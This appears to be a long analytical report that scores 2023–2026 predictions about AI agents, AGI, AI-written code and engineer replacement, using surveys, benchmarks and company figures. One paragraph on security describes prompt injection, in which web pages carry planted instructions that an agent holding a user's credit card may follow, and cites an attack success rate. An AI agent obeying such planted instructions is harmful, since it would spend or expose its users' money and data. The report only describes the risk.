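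Agents built on the same basic loop now write software, operate desktop computers and compile research reports, but they still need supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in February that early users of always-on agents found them fragile and laborious to manage. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that most successful agents still needed frequent human check-ins or worked only on narrow, well-defined tasks. His account fits the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured up to mid-2026.

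### Scoring the two kinds of claim

Dataconomy's claim was about the present, so it could be scored as soon as it appeared. It could mean that BabyAGI had roughly the range of human intellect, or at least that it could do a wide variety of tasks crudely. AutoGPT's GAIA score counts against both readings, since AutoGPT had more tools than BabyAGI and used the same model. Kahn's "definitely not AGI" directly contradicted the claim and was right.

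Sullivan's claim of an "important step" toward AGI is too vague to score. It has no date, and people can't tell whether something was a step toward AGI until they agree on what AGI is and how to reach it. Sequoia Capital's two possibilities get no row because together they covered almost any outcome.

Latent Space's "killer app" claim also had an immediate deadline. On the narrow reading, some kind of agent had to become a product that people use for real work. Programming tools such as Bolt.new did so late, from the second half of 2024. The broad reading requires an agent that can pursue almost any high-level goal on its own, such as starting and running a business, one of the essay's examples. Agents that still need frequent checks don't meet that requirement. The essay's forecast about handing over control runs to 2033.

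Chen's "next generation" arrived in mid-2024, if that means the models that made Bolt.new possible. Lee says agents began to finish some multi-step jobs dependably in the second half of that year. If Chen meant that kind of reliability, his prediction came true on time, but it has not come true if he meant agents that work reliably without supervision on any task they encounter. Piltch's "very quickly" is too vague to score, although the two programs he was writing about had lost most of their users by the end of the year.

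In the table, a dash for the delay ratio means that the claim allowed no time, had no deadline or is not yet due.

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataconomy (BabyAGI is AGI) | July 2023 or later | immediate | none | not met so far | not met so far | – |
| Sullivan (a step toward AGI) | April 2023 | none | "suggest" | too vague to score | too vague to score | – |
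| Latent Space (agents are a killer app) | April 2023 | immediate | none | met late | not met so far | – |
| Latent Space (people hand over control in stages) | April 2023 | April 2033 | "probably" | not yet due | not yet due | – |
| Chen (next models make agents work) | spring 2023 | mid-2024 | "maybe" | met on time | not met so far | narrow: 1; broad: about 3, still open |

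## Was 2025 the year of AI agents?

By January 2025, agents could finish some multi-step tasks, and executives at the companies selling them made predictions for the end of the year. Much of what they predicted came true in programming and in a few narrow jobs, such as answering customers' questions, but not in office work generally. The label "year of AI agents" fitted better by early 2026, though still mainly in programming.

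### Four claims in their original words

Altman posted his prediction on January 5 (VentureBeat, 2025). He wrote that the first agents may join the workforce in 2025 and that they may materially change what companies produce. The second claim could fail even if the first came true, and a small number of working agents would be enough to make the first true, since it covers only the "first" agents. Later accounts were looser. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents. It was not* summed up the prediction as agents that would "completely upturn the workplace", and Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, dropped the "may".

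Weil said in Davos on January 21 that he thought this was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he added that OpenAI would be able to do that, "no question". The remarks Axios quoted do not include the phrase in its headline. In March he repeated and expanded the claim. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) quotes him saying that users could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work", with several agents solving problems for one person.

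Amodei made his prediction to the Financial Times the same January. Marcus quotes him as saying that 2025 would be the year when AI "can do" the work of "a PhD student or an early degree professional". City AM's version mentions only the PhD student. The prediction Marcus quotes is easier to meet, because AI would have to match only one of the two.

Benioff set his target earlier, on September 12, 2024, when Salesforce announced Agentforce, its software for building agents. He described a "vision" of one billion agents by the end of 2025 (Salesforce, 2024). A week later he told Bloomberg Television that Salesforce wanted a billion agents with its customers "in the next 12 months", which brings the deadline forward to September 2025 (Ford and Chang, 2024, *Salesforce shares surge on news of CEO Benioff’s billion-agent AI strategy*).

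Both versions are plans. Zuckerberg's remark that Meta was working on coding agents got no score because it was a plan, but it also had no date. Benioff gave a number and a deadline, and Salesforce went ahead with the plan, so his target can be scored as a claim that the plan would succeed. The table labels it as a target, and it doesn't count towards calibration because a "vision" expresses no particular level of confidence.

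### What the companies released

OpenAI released Operator early in 2025. It worked in its own web browser and could book flights, order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and complete purchases, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Weil was in charge of OpenAI's products, so he presumably knew about Operator when he spoke in Davos.

By the summer OpenAI had also released ChatGPT agent. Besides browsing, it could look up a user's calendar, download a file, run commands on it and check the result on screen. OpenAI warned that the product was at an early stage, could make mistakes, and created new risks when given access to a user's data and logged-in websites.

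Competitors released similar products. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome could read web pages, fill in forms and move around a site, and Perplexity and OpenAI brought out browsers with built-in agents. Google was more cautious, and in the summer its Project Astra was open only to trusted testers on a waiting list.

The two main coding agents also appeared in 2025. Radical Ventures (2025), an investment firm, dates Anthropic's Claude Code to February and OpenAI's Codex to May. With either one, a programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent edits the files, runs the program and tries to fix whatever breaks.

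Even Marcus, who had predicted that agents would be unreliable, agreed in the summer that all the big companies had introduced them. The dispute was about how well the agents worked.

### Fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu

Newport argued in January 2026 that the promise had failed. Agents had become good at programming, he wrote, but the skill hadn't carried over to other work as had seemed natural, and no other occupation got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He concluded that nobody knows how to build the digital employees the industry had promised.

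One menu on one website is weak evidence of how often agents fail, but other users had similar trouble. A reader of Marcus's newsletter, whose employer paid for ChatGPT agent, tried it on his own job and got a mangled report with outdated information and footnotes that had turned into gibberish. He said the best passages came almost word for word from his company's existing research. An influencer usually enthusiastic about AI asked whether anyone used the product, because he couldn't find a task that suited it.

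These are anecdotes, and people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Radical Ventures' verdict is stronger evidence because the firm was judging its own prediction. At the end of 2024 it forecast that web agents would go mainstream in 2025 and become the next major "killer application" in consumer AI. A year later it marked the forecast wrong. None of the products had seen serious mainstream adoption, mainly because they worked well in demos but were not reliable enough for everyday use. The firm still thinks agents will inevitably take over most tasks people do by hand on the internet, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh.

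Security was another obstacle. An agent that reads web pages may encounter instructions planted by an attacker, and if it has access to a credit card, it can do serious damage by following them. Marcus cites a large study by Andy Zou, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, and others, in which attackers defeated even the most secure system 1.45% of the time. Because an attacker can try thousands of times, a rate that might be tolerable for a chatbot could be dangerous for an agent.

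Holmes (2025) came to much the same view as Newport in *A Reality Check on Agents*. Software companies had offered about seven types of agent for white-collar tasks such as finance, sales and human resources, but truly autonomous agents had not arrived. Technology leaders were telling customers to expect less.

### The counter-case from programming

Newport describes Claude Code and Codex as achievements of "previous years" that had given the industry reason for optimism. Radical Ventures dates both launches to 2025, so the two products belong among that year's results, which weakens Newport's case considerably. Altman had written of the "first" agents and did not say which occupation they would enter.

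Customers were willing to pay for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was on track for annualised revenue of close to $10 billion by the end of the year, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. The comparison slightly overstates the growth, because an annualised figure projects the latest sales over twelve months, while the 2024 figure covers a whole year's actual sales. The Anthropic figure also includes everything the company sells, not just agents. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion over the same year, but Radical Ventures names ChatGPT as the main cause. The revenue is therefore good evidence of demand for AI but weaker evidence of demand for agents, and it doesn't measure how much more customers produced.

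One of Newport's readers suggested that programming came first because writing code is a far more structured problem than ordering airline tickets or negotiating house prices. The same reader thought that executives had more to gain from coding agents, since they might employ fewer people, while a browsing agent mostly benefits consumers and junior staff. Training probably mattered too, because software can check whether a program works, so companies could use the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for R1. It is much harder to check automatically whether an agent has written a good report or chosen a good hotel.

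### Tests of office and computer work

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, gives agents office tasks in a simulated company. Marcus cites a July 2025 Futurism article that reported failure rates of 70% on some of the benchmark's tasks. Agents that fail this often can't replace office workers, though they might still save time for a worker who checks the results.

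The company Penrose tested AI models on a longer task, keeping track of account balances over a year, using real data from payment services such as Stripe. Errors accumulated over the months. This is a particular problem in bookkeeping because each month starts from the previous month's closing balance, so one wrong entry makes all the later totals wrong. Penrose ran the test before ChatGPT agent came out, so it doesn't measure the best agent of 2025. Marcus acknowledged this but doubted that the result would be very different.

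Scores on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs, rose quickly. Anthropic's models scored under 15% when the company first let them control a computer. Frontier Voices' *Agents*, a collection of remarks by AI executives, gives a score of 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026. Because scores rose so much, the failure rates from mid-2025 are a poor guide to what later agents can do, though a model scoring 72.5% still fails more than one task in four.

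Some evidence supports Amodei's comparison with a PhD student. Radical Ventures reports that three start-ups, Sakana, Autoscience and Intology, built systems that produced research papers entirely on their own in the first half of 2025. Reviewers at major AI conferences accepted the papers without knowing that a machine had done the research. Two of the three appeared at workshops, which usually have lower standards than the main programme, but Intology's appeared in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. An accepted paper is roughly what a university expects of a PhD student, so the systems showed that capability at least once, in one field. The acceptances alone don't show how often the systems failed, or whether they could manage the years of work that a doctorate involves.

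### From experiments to ordinary use

Surveys from around 2025 give very different pictures of how common agents were, largely because they asked about different stages. City AM and Kell report these results:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1,000 developers of business AI | 99% were developing agents |
| Gartner | leaders in marketing technology | 81% were piloting or using agents |
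| McKinsey | companies | 62% were experimenting with agents, and nearly a quarter were scaling them somewhere |
| Deloitte | organisations | 30% were exploring agents, and 11% were using them in production |

The IBM figure is the least informative, since developers can build agents that nobody ends up using. IBM's Maryam Ashoori still took it as confirmation that 2025 would be "the year of the agent". The McKinsey and Deloitte figures are closer to what Altman was talking about. McKinsey also found that no more than 10% of companies were scaling agents in any one business function, such as marketing or IT. Nearly half of Gartner's respondents said that the tools had not performed as promised.

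Some agents did useful work in 2025. Capital One built one for car dealerships that answers buyers' questions and books test drives. The company told Kell that it was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. PepsiCo used agents to test software, and they found technical gaps that its staff would have missed. At the property company JLL, an agent can adjust a building's temperature after a tenant complains. These tasks are all narrow, and Capital One deliberately started with low-risk ones.

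Salesforce used its own product on its support website. At first customers asked questions that the agent couldn't answer, and some replies took too long. Salesforce improved the agent, which had handled more than 2 million interactions by December. Benioff said that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". That is a large economic effect at one company, but Benioff was selling the agents and so had a reason to credit them.

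Few companies reported such results. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% reported measurable returns from AI, and most of those put the gains at under 5% of profits. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, told Kell that besides building agents, companies had to write new rules and decide who would supervise the agents. City AM adds that agents have to work through existing finance and personnel systems, which were not designed for software that makes its own decisions. At some companies agents created extra work because people had to override them, audit them and fix their mistakes.

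### Does 2026 fit better?

In January 2026, OODA Loop passed on a report from Davos that "this will actually be the year of agentic AI", the same label 2025 had been given. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said its Gemini 3 model had reached milestones that would let agents spread. Bill McDermott, the head of the software company ServiceNow, said he was already using agents to automate his IT department and had moved the employees to other work. He thought other chief executives were ready to do the same.

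The claim had more support this time. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that by February agents were doing weeks of manual labour in minutes and Silicon Valley was in a frenzy over them, though the frenzy was largely confined to software engineering. James Wang of the chipmaker Cerebras guessed in a social media post that about a million people were using Codex or Claude, and said he had never seen a larger gap between a group of technology users and everyone else. His figure is rough, but it suggests how few people were involved.

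So early 2026 fits better if the phrase means that agents could do more, as the boom in programming and the OSWorld score suggest. There is much less support for early 2026 if the phrase means that companies in general earned more because of AI, since the boom had barely spread beyond software engineering. Profit is an imperfect measure, since a company could produce more with agents but spend the gain on the agents themselves or pass it on in lower prices. Profits may also lag, because companies that are still expanding their use of a technology have to pay for it before they benefit.

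### Scoring the claims

Read narrowly, Altman's first claim was that some agents would regularly do work that employees would otherwise do. Coding agents and Salesforce's support agent met it on time. Newport reads the claim more broadly, to mean that people would assign projects to agents as they would to employees, across many occupations. In 2025 agents could do parts of many jobs, but they were dependable enough for regular use mainly in programming and narrow services, and they affected employment at only a few companies. On the broad reading, the claim was "partly met".

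His second claim, about economic effect, is true if it means a material change at some companies and Benioff is right about why Salesforce's support department shrank. If it means companies in general, McKinsey's survey is strong evidence against it for 2025, and the boom of early 2026 was too concentrated in software engineering to change that.

Weil's claim and his two examples are linked closely enough to count as one prediction. ChatGPT could act on websites by the summer of 2025, well before his deadline. On the broad reading, it also had to do such errands reliably enough that people would routinely delegate them. His March remark about letting it "go off" supports that reading. Radical Ventures' verdict shows that web agents missed this standard in 2025, and the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured up to mid-2026 suggests that they still miss it. Weil made no claim about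 output or jobs.

Amodei's claim is about capability, so reliability and economic effect don't count for or against him. The accepted research papers meet the narrow reading of his claim. The broad reading requires AI to do most of what such a person does, in most fields. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described models as "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and as having gone beyond that in code. "Beginning to" is weaker than his original "can do", so even by his own account the broad claim is only partly met.

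Salesforce had closed 18,000 Agentforce deals by December 2025. Reaching a billion agents would have required an average of more than 55,000 per deal. Even with ten times as many deals by October 2026, the average would have to be more than 5,500. By comparison, JLL, a large company, had 34 agents in discovery and development. The target was a number of agents, not a level of performance, and it failed by so much that the result is the same under either reading.

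Calibration depends heavily on the choice of reading. Weil's "no question" means 100% if taken literally, which gives a Brier score of 0 on the narrow reading and 1 on the broad one. His milder "I think" resembles "I would guess", so it counts as 50% or 70%. Altman's claim about output scores better on the narrow reading if "may" counts as 70%, and on the broad one if it counts as 30%.

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
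|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (agents join the workforce) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "may" | met on time | partly met | narrow: 1 or less; broad: above 1.7, still open |
| Altman (agents change companies' output) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "may" | met on time | not met so far | narrow: 1 or less; broad: above 1.7, still open |
| Weil (ChatGPT does things in the real world) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "I think", then "no question" | met on time | not met so far | narrow: below 1; broad: above 1.7, still open |
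| Amodei (AI matches a PhD student or early-career professional) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "I think" | met on time | partly met | narrow: 1 or less; broad: above 1.7, still open |
| Benioff (a billion agents) | September 2024 | narrow: end of 2025; broad: September 2025 | target | not met so far | not met so far | narrow: above 1.5; broad: above 2; both still open |
| Radical Ventures (web agents go mainstream) | end of 2024 | end of 2025 | none | not met so far | not met so far | above 1.7, still open |

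## Did AI come to write 90% of code?

Agents came closest to the predictions for 2025 in programming. In March of that year, Amodei made an unusually exact prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong about the software industry as a whole. At his own company, Anthropic, the prediction came true up to a year late, if the company's figures are right.

### An answer about jobs

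Amodei made the prediction on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, after its president, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Amodei used programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. He described a world where AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

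He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other people's code and whether its design was secure. He expected AI to eventually take over these tasks too, but gave no date.

"The code" could mean all the code in the world, the code that large firms merge into their products, or the code at Anthropic. (To merge code is to add a finished change to the shared version of a program.) The first meaning fits the transcript best, because Amodei was answering a question about employment in general and never said "at Anthropic". The second is perhaps also plausible, since a prediction about jobs concerns code that someone would pay for. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which may refer to his own company's experience, but he could have been using that experience to forecast the whole industry. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic,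 IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code. A photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast.

"Writing 90%" could refer to lines of code or to useful work. In the transcript, Amodei separated writing code from deciding what it should do, so he was predicting AI's share of the code, not of a programmer's job.

### "Absolutely true", but not uniformly

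In autumn 2025 Benioff interviewed Amodei, who said that some people thought his prediction was wrong but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the prediction had failed even at Anthropic. It estimated that seven months after the claim, AI was writing about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but roughly 50% on average across the company. The share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it included any useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. But that code is hard to measure, and people don't usually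 count it when they discuss how much a programmer has written.

The 50% is an estimate based partly on private conversations with employees, which outsiders can't check. But Redwood had little reason to play AI down, since the same post puts the chance that AI systems will take over the world within ten years at about 20%. Amodei's own remarks also fit Redwood's account. In September 2025 he gave the share at Anthropic as "70, 80, 90%".

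In the interview with Patel in early 2026, Amodei said he had meant lines of code, and that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He called that measure "a very weak criterion". He said people had misheard him as saying that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He described a progression in which AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks, then all of today's tasks, and demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that.

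This is a fair answer to anyone who took the prediction to be about dismissals, but it doesn't answer Redwood, which had also counted lines of code. It is also a smaller claim than the original, because the prediction Amodei made to Froman was not limited to "some places".

Redwood considered it charitable to judge him on Anthropic alone, and the figures support that view. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put AI's share of the company's code at 70% to 90%, while a study published that month in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from the United States that it examined on GitHub. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* thought the test was uncharitable, because building AI is more complex than most programming, so if AI wrote 90% of all code, its share at Anthropic should be lower. His argument assumes that everyone uses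 AI equally, but Anthropic's engineers have an unusual incentive to use Claude, since they are also testing their own product.

The prediction is therefore much easier to meet if it covers only Anthropic's code. Little in the transcript supports this reading, but this report uses it as the narrow reading because even Amodei's critics accepted it for the sake of argument. The broad reading covers all code.

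### What counts as code written by AI

Older coding tools suggest the next few words or lines while a programmer types. The software can record which suggestions she accepts, and her employer can divide the accepted text by all the text she enters. This method counts a suggestion as AI-written even if she later rewrites most of it.

Counting only merged lines is stricter, because it leaves out code that nobody kept. It is also harder, because someone has to trace each line to a person or an AI after both have worked on the same files. A company that counts all the code its staff run, including experiments and one-off scripts, will usually report a higher AI share, because people leave so much of that work to AI.

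In September 2025, The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade Amodei's prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the products people use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the two estimates show that the choice of measure can roughly halve the result.

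AI's share of code also depends on the type of software. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of the code for the parts of websites and apps that users see. He put the share much lower for the systems behind them.

Even people at the same company give different figures. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had not written a line himself for more than two months. He said AI's share of the code across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", well above the range the company's spokesperson gave.

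### The company figures

Google reported that AI generated more than 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, put Microsoft's share at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce has given a similar figure. Anthropic's numbers rose fastest. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

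The latest figure comes from Anthropic's autumn 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

| Date | Company | Share written by AI | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | over 25% | new code |
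| before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | merged code |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | about 30% | not specified |
| autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | new code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | not specified |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | new code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | over 90% | "contributions" |

The companies reported all these figures themselves, and high numbers help them sell their AI tools. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also says that no third party has independently verified several of the company's operating metrics. Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish its share in a more official document and explain how it measured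 it. The filing is an official document, but it still lacks that explanation.

### When did Anthropic pass 90%?

The generous deadline was September 2025, six months after the claim. In January 2026, ten months after the claim, the spokesperson's range still went no higher than 90%. If the company crossed the 90% mark only after that, the delay ratio is above 10/6, or about 1.7. The September 2026 figure came 18 months after the claim, so the ratio is at most 18/6, or 3, if a "contribution" is roughly comparable to a merged line of code.

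The May 2026 figure falls between these dates, at 14 months. That figure was "more than 80%", so the company may already have reached 90%. If it had not, the ratio is above 14/6, or about 2.3.

Claude's share could be below or above 90%. Anthropic would probably have said "more than 90%" if it could, which suggests that the measured share was lower. But Anthropic considers its measure conservative. Its software fails to trace some of Claude's lines, and ordinary programs automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, ordinary programs generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude's share is then 82% of all lines but 91% of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

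If the ratio is between 2.3 and 3, the most likely date for AI to reach 90% of merged lines, as the company counts them, is between May and September 2026. Redwood, which had criticized Amodei's prediction, expected it to come true in 9 to 15 months, or by June 2026, so Redwood may also have been slightly too optimistic.

### Two in five pull requests

The best recent evidence on code in general comes from GitHub. Programmers there submit changes as "pull requests", which other people usually review before merging them. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents opened more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

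AI's share of code could be higher than this, because people also use AI in their own pull requests, or lower, because some of the agents' pull requests are never merged. If all pull requests were the same size, and agents started exactly 40% of them and wrote all the code in those, AI would have to write 83% of the code in people's own pull requests to bring the total to 90%. No figure for the industry comes near that. The broad reading was far from true in 2025 and was probably still false 18 months after the claim.

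The day after Amodei spoke, Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said that AI might write 20% to 30% of code, "not 90%". Krishna was much closer for September 2025, when Amodei's six months ran out. But he gave no date, and his range looks too low as a lasting limit now that agents start more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub and Google reports 75%.

### Ninety percent of the lines, much less of the work

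A high share of AI-written code need not mean that programmers get much more done, because the total amount of code also changes. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write the same 100 by hand while AI adds 900 lines of tests, charts and small tools she would previously have done without. AI would then write 90% of her code without replacing any of her work. GitHub's totals suggest that the amount of code is growing quickly. Programmers and agents saved about one billion changes there in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week.

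AI also tends to get the easier code. One commenter on Redwood's post imagined a company with nine simple web apps written entirely by AI and a tenth project, containing its most valuable algorithms, written mostly by hand. Another said that Claude Code nominally wrote over 90% of his lines but mostly acted as "a more heavily automated keyboard", and did something interesting by itself perhaps 10% of the time. Patel similarly told Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense, so a share of lines doesn't measure a gain in productivity.

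Writing code is also only part of the job. If a programmer spends 40% of her time typing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% remains, so she works at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Redwood guessed that AI writing 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, though one of its readers expected it to make them at least four times as productive.

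Anthropic's figures show how far code volume and productivity can differ. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this is also too high. The share filing gives an average for the third quarter of more than 45 times the 2024 volume. The two measures of volume may differ, but it is implausible that engineers became more than five times as productive between the second and third quarters.

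### Scoring the claims

Amodei's claim is about what AI does in ordinary use, so the example of a few engineers who let Claude write all their code can't settle it. AI reached his 90% late on the narrow reading and has not reached it so far on the broad one, which also sets a shorter deadline of three months.

Amodei's twelve-month prediction came due in March 2026, when AI was still writing only around 80% of Anthropic's code. The figure of "more than 90%" in September doesn't establish that AI writes "essentially all" of the company's code. Amodei told Patel that productivity differs greatly between 90% and 100%.

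Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI efforts within 18 months, and that period has now ended. Scoring the guess requires AI's share of merged code in those projects. That share had probably passed 50% by then, since Google's and Anthropic's had company-wide, but competitors' figures can't substitute for Meta's. The claim is also too specific to be marked as vague, so it gets no verdict until there is a reliable figure for that code.

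For calibration, Amodei's "I think" counts as a 50% or 70% chance, as Weil's did. He missed the deadline on both readings, so his penalty is 0.25 or 0.49. Redwood put the implied chance at about 65%, assuming Amodei thought four and a half months was as likely to be too short as too long, which gives a penalty of 0.42. Because he used "may" in his second claim, the penalty for that claim is 0.09, 0.25 or 0.49.

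Redwood's author had expected the first prediction to fail. He estimates he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", meaning he gave failure slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. He worked this out afterwards and had not published a forecast, so it doesn't count in the comparison.

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
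| Amodei (AI writes 90% of code) | March 2025 | narrow: September 2025; broad: June 2025 | "I think" | met late | not met so far | narrow: between 1.7 and 3, probably above 2.3; broad: above 6, still open |
| Amodei (AI writes essentially all code) | March 2025 | March 2026 | "may" | not met so far | not met so far | above 1.5, still open |
| Zuckerberg (AI writes most code for Meta's AI efforts) | spring 2025 | narrow: autumn 2026; broad: spring 2026 | "I would guess" | no verdict | no verdict | – |
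| Krishna (20–30% of code, not 90%) | March 2025 | narrow: September 2025; broad: none | "I think" | held to its deadline | overturned | – |

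## Did AI software engineers replace staff?

A company can have AI write most of its code and still keep all its programmers. Five predictions from 2024 and 2025, all now past their deadlines, were about programmers or about software that would work as a programmer. Only one, from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that AI would replace most programmers, and it was wrong. Agents now do much of an engineer's coding, and the software company Salesforce did stop adding engineers, but most programmers have not lost their jobs to AI.

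### Five claims, one about replacement

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, its chief executive, Wu (2024), called Devin a "skilled teammate" that could "independently complete tasks for you to review" and wrote that it could carry out complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. He wrote that engineers could focus on more interesting problems, but did not say that Devin would replace anyone.

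Matt Garman took over Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that June. In a leaked recording of a talk to employees that month, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code*, he said that in 24 months, "or some amount of time", it was "possible that most developers are not coding". *Amazon cloud chief* (2024) reported that he expected AI to create more opportunities for developers, although ITPro's *AWS CEO Matt Garman thinks AI coding tools could herald the end* made his remark sound like a threat to the profession.

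In January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". He also said, according to Sportskeeda, that AI engineers would "over time" build a lot of Meta's code "instead of people engineers", but he gave no date for this. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* combined the two statements and reported that an AI able to replace mid-level engineers would probably arrive that year. Later that month, Zuckerberg told investors that 2025 would be the year when such an agent "becomes possible to build", according to Fortune (2025), which is easier to achieve than having one at work.

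Benioff's claim was about hiring. *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* (Martin, December 2024) reported that he gave a 30% gain in productivity as a reason. He was less certain on another podcast, saying Salesforce was "seriously debating" the idea and "maybe" wouldn't hire anybody in engineering (ITPro, *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*). On an earnings call he dropped the "maybe" and said, "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year" (TechRadar, *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*).

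In Washington on April 10, 2025, Schmidt predicted that AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He presented this as something "we believe, as an industry". An unofficial transcript, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, shows that part of his evidence was a claim by OpenAI and Anthropic that AI was generating around 10% to 20% of the code in their research programmes. Even if that figure was right, it concerned code at two companies with an unusual interest in AI, and he used it to support a forecast about programmers' jobs everywhere.

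### What Devin's launch score measured

Cognition tested Devin on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each began as a bug report or feature request on GitHub that somebody later resolved. The agent receives the report or request, along with the project's files as they were at the time, and edits the files. A program then runs tests, at least one of which failed before the edits. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

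Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). It had up to 45 minutes for each and no help from a person. The best earlier result without help was 1.96%, and a model that was told which files to edit had reached 4.80%. Devin was a large advance but still failed on about six problems in seven.

In one attempt the report describes, Devin copied a faulty line from the bug report, ran a test, got an error and corrected the line. Marcus's arithmetic about twenty-step tasks leaves out this kind of repair. In another attempt, Devin had to add the same option to a series of datasets, but it missed two and got no credit. A few problems were unfair. For example, one test required an error message whose exact wording appeared only in the test.

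SWE-bench measures whether an agent can make a described change that passes hidden tests. It leaves out much of an engineer's job, such as working out what a customer needs or writing code that colleagues can maintain. Cognition also ran the evaluation itself, although it published Devin's edits so others could check them.

### Three successes in twenty tasks

Independent users had less success with Devin. Three programmers at the research company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks from their own work. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 results were inconclusive (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*).

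Devin began well by copying data from one web service into a spreadsheet and guiding the user through the account settings it needed. It also followed instructions sent from a phone to build a program that checked claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Its third success was research on how to build a chat bot, which the team found useful even though some of the code was wrong. All five attempts to modify an existing project failed.

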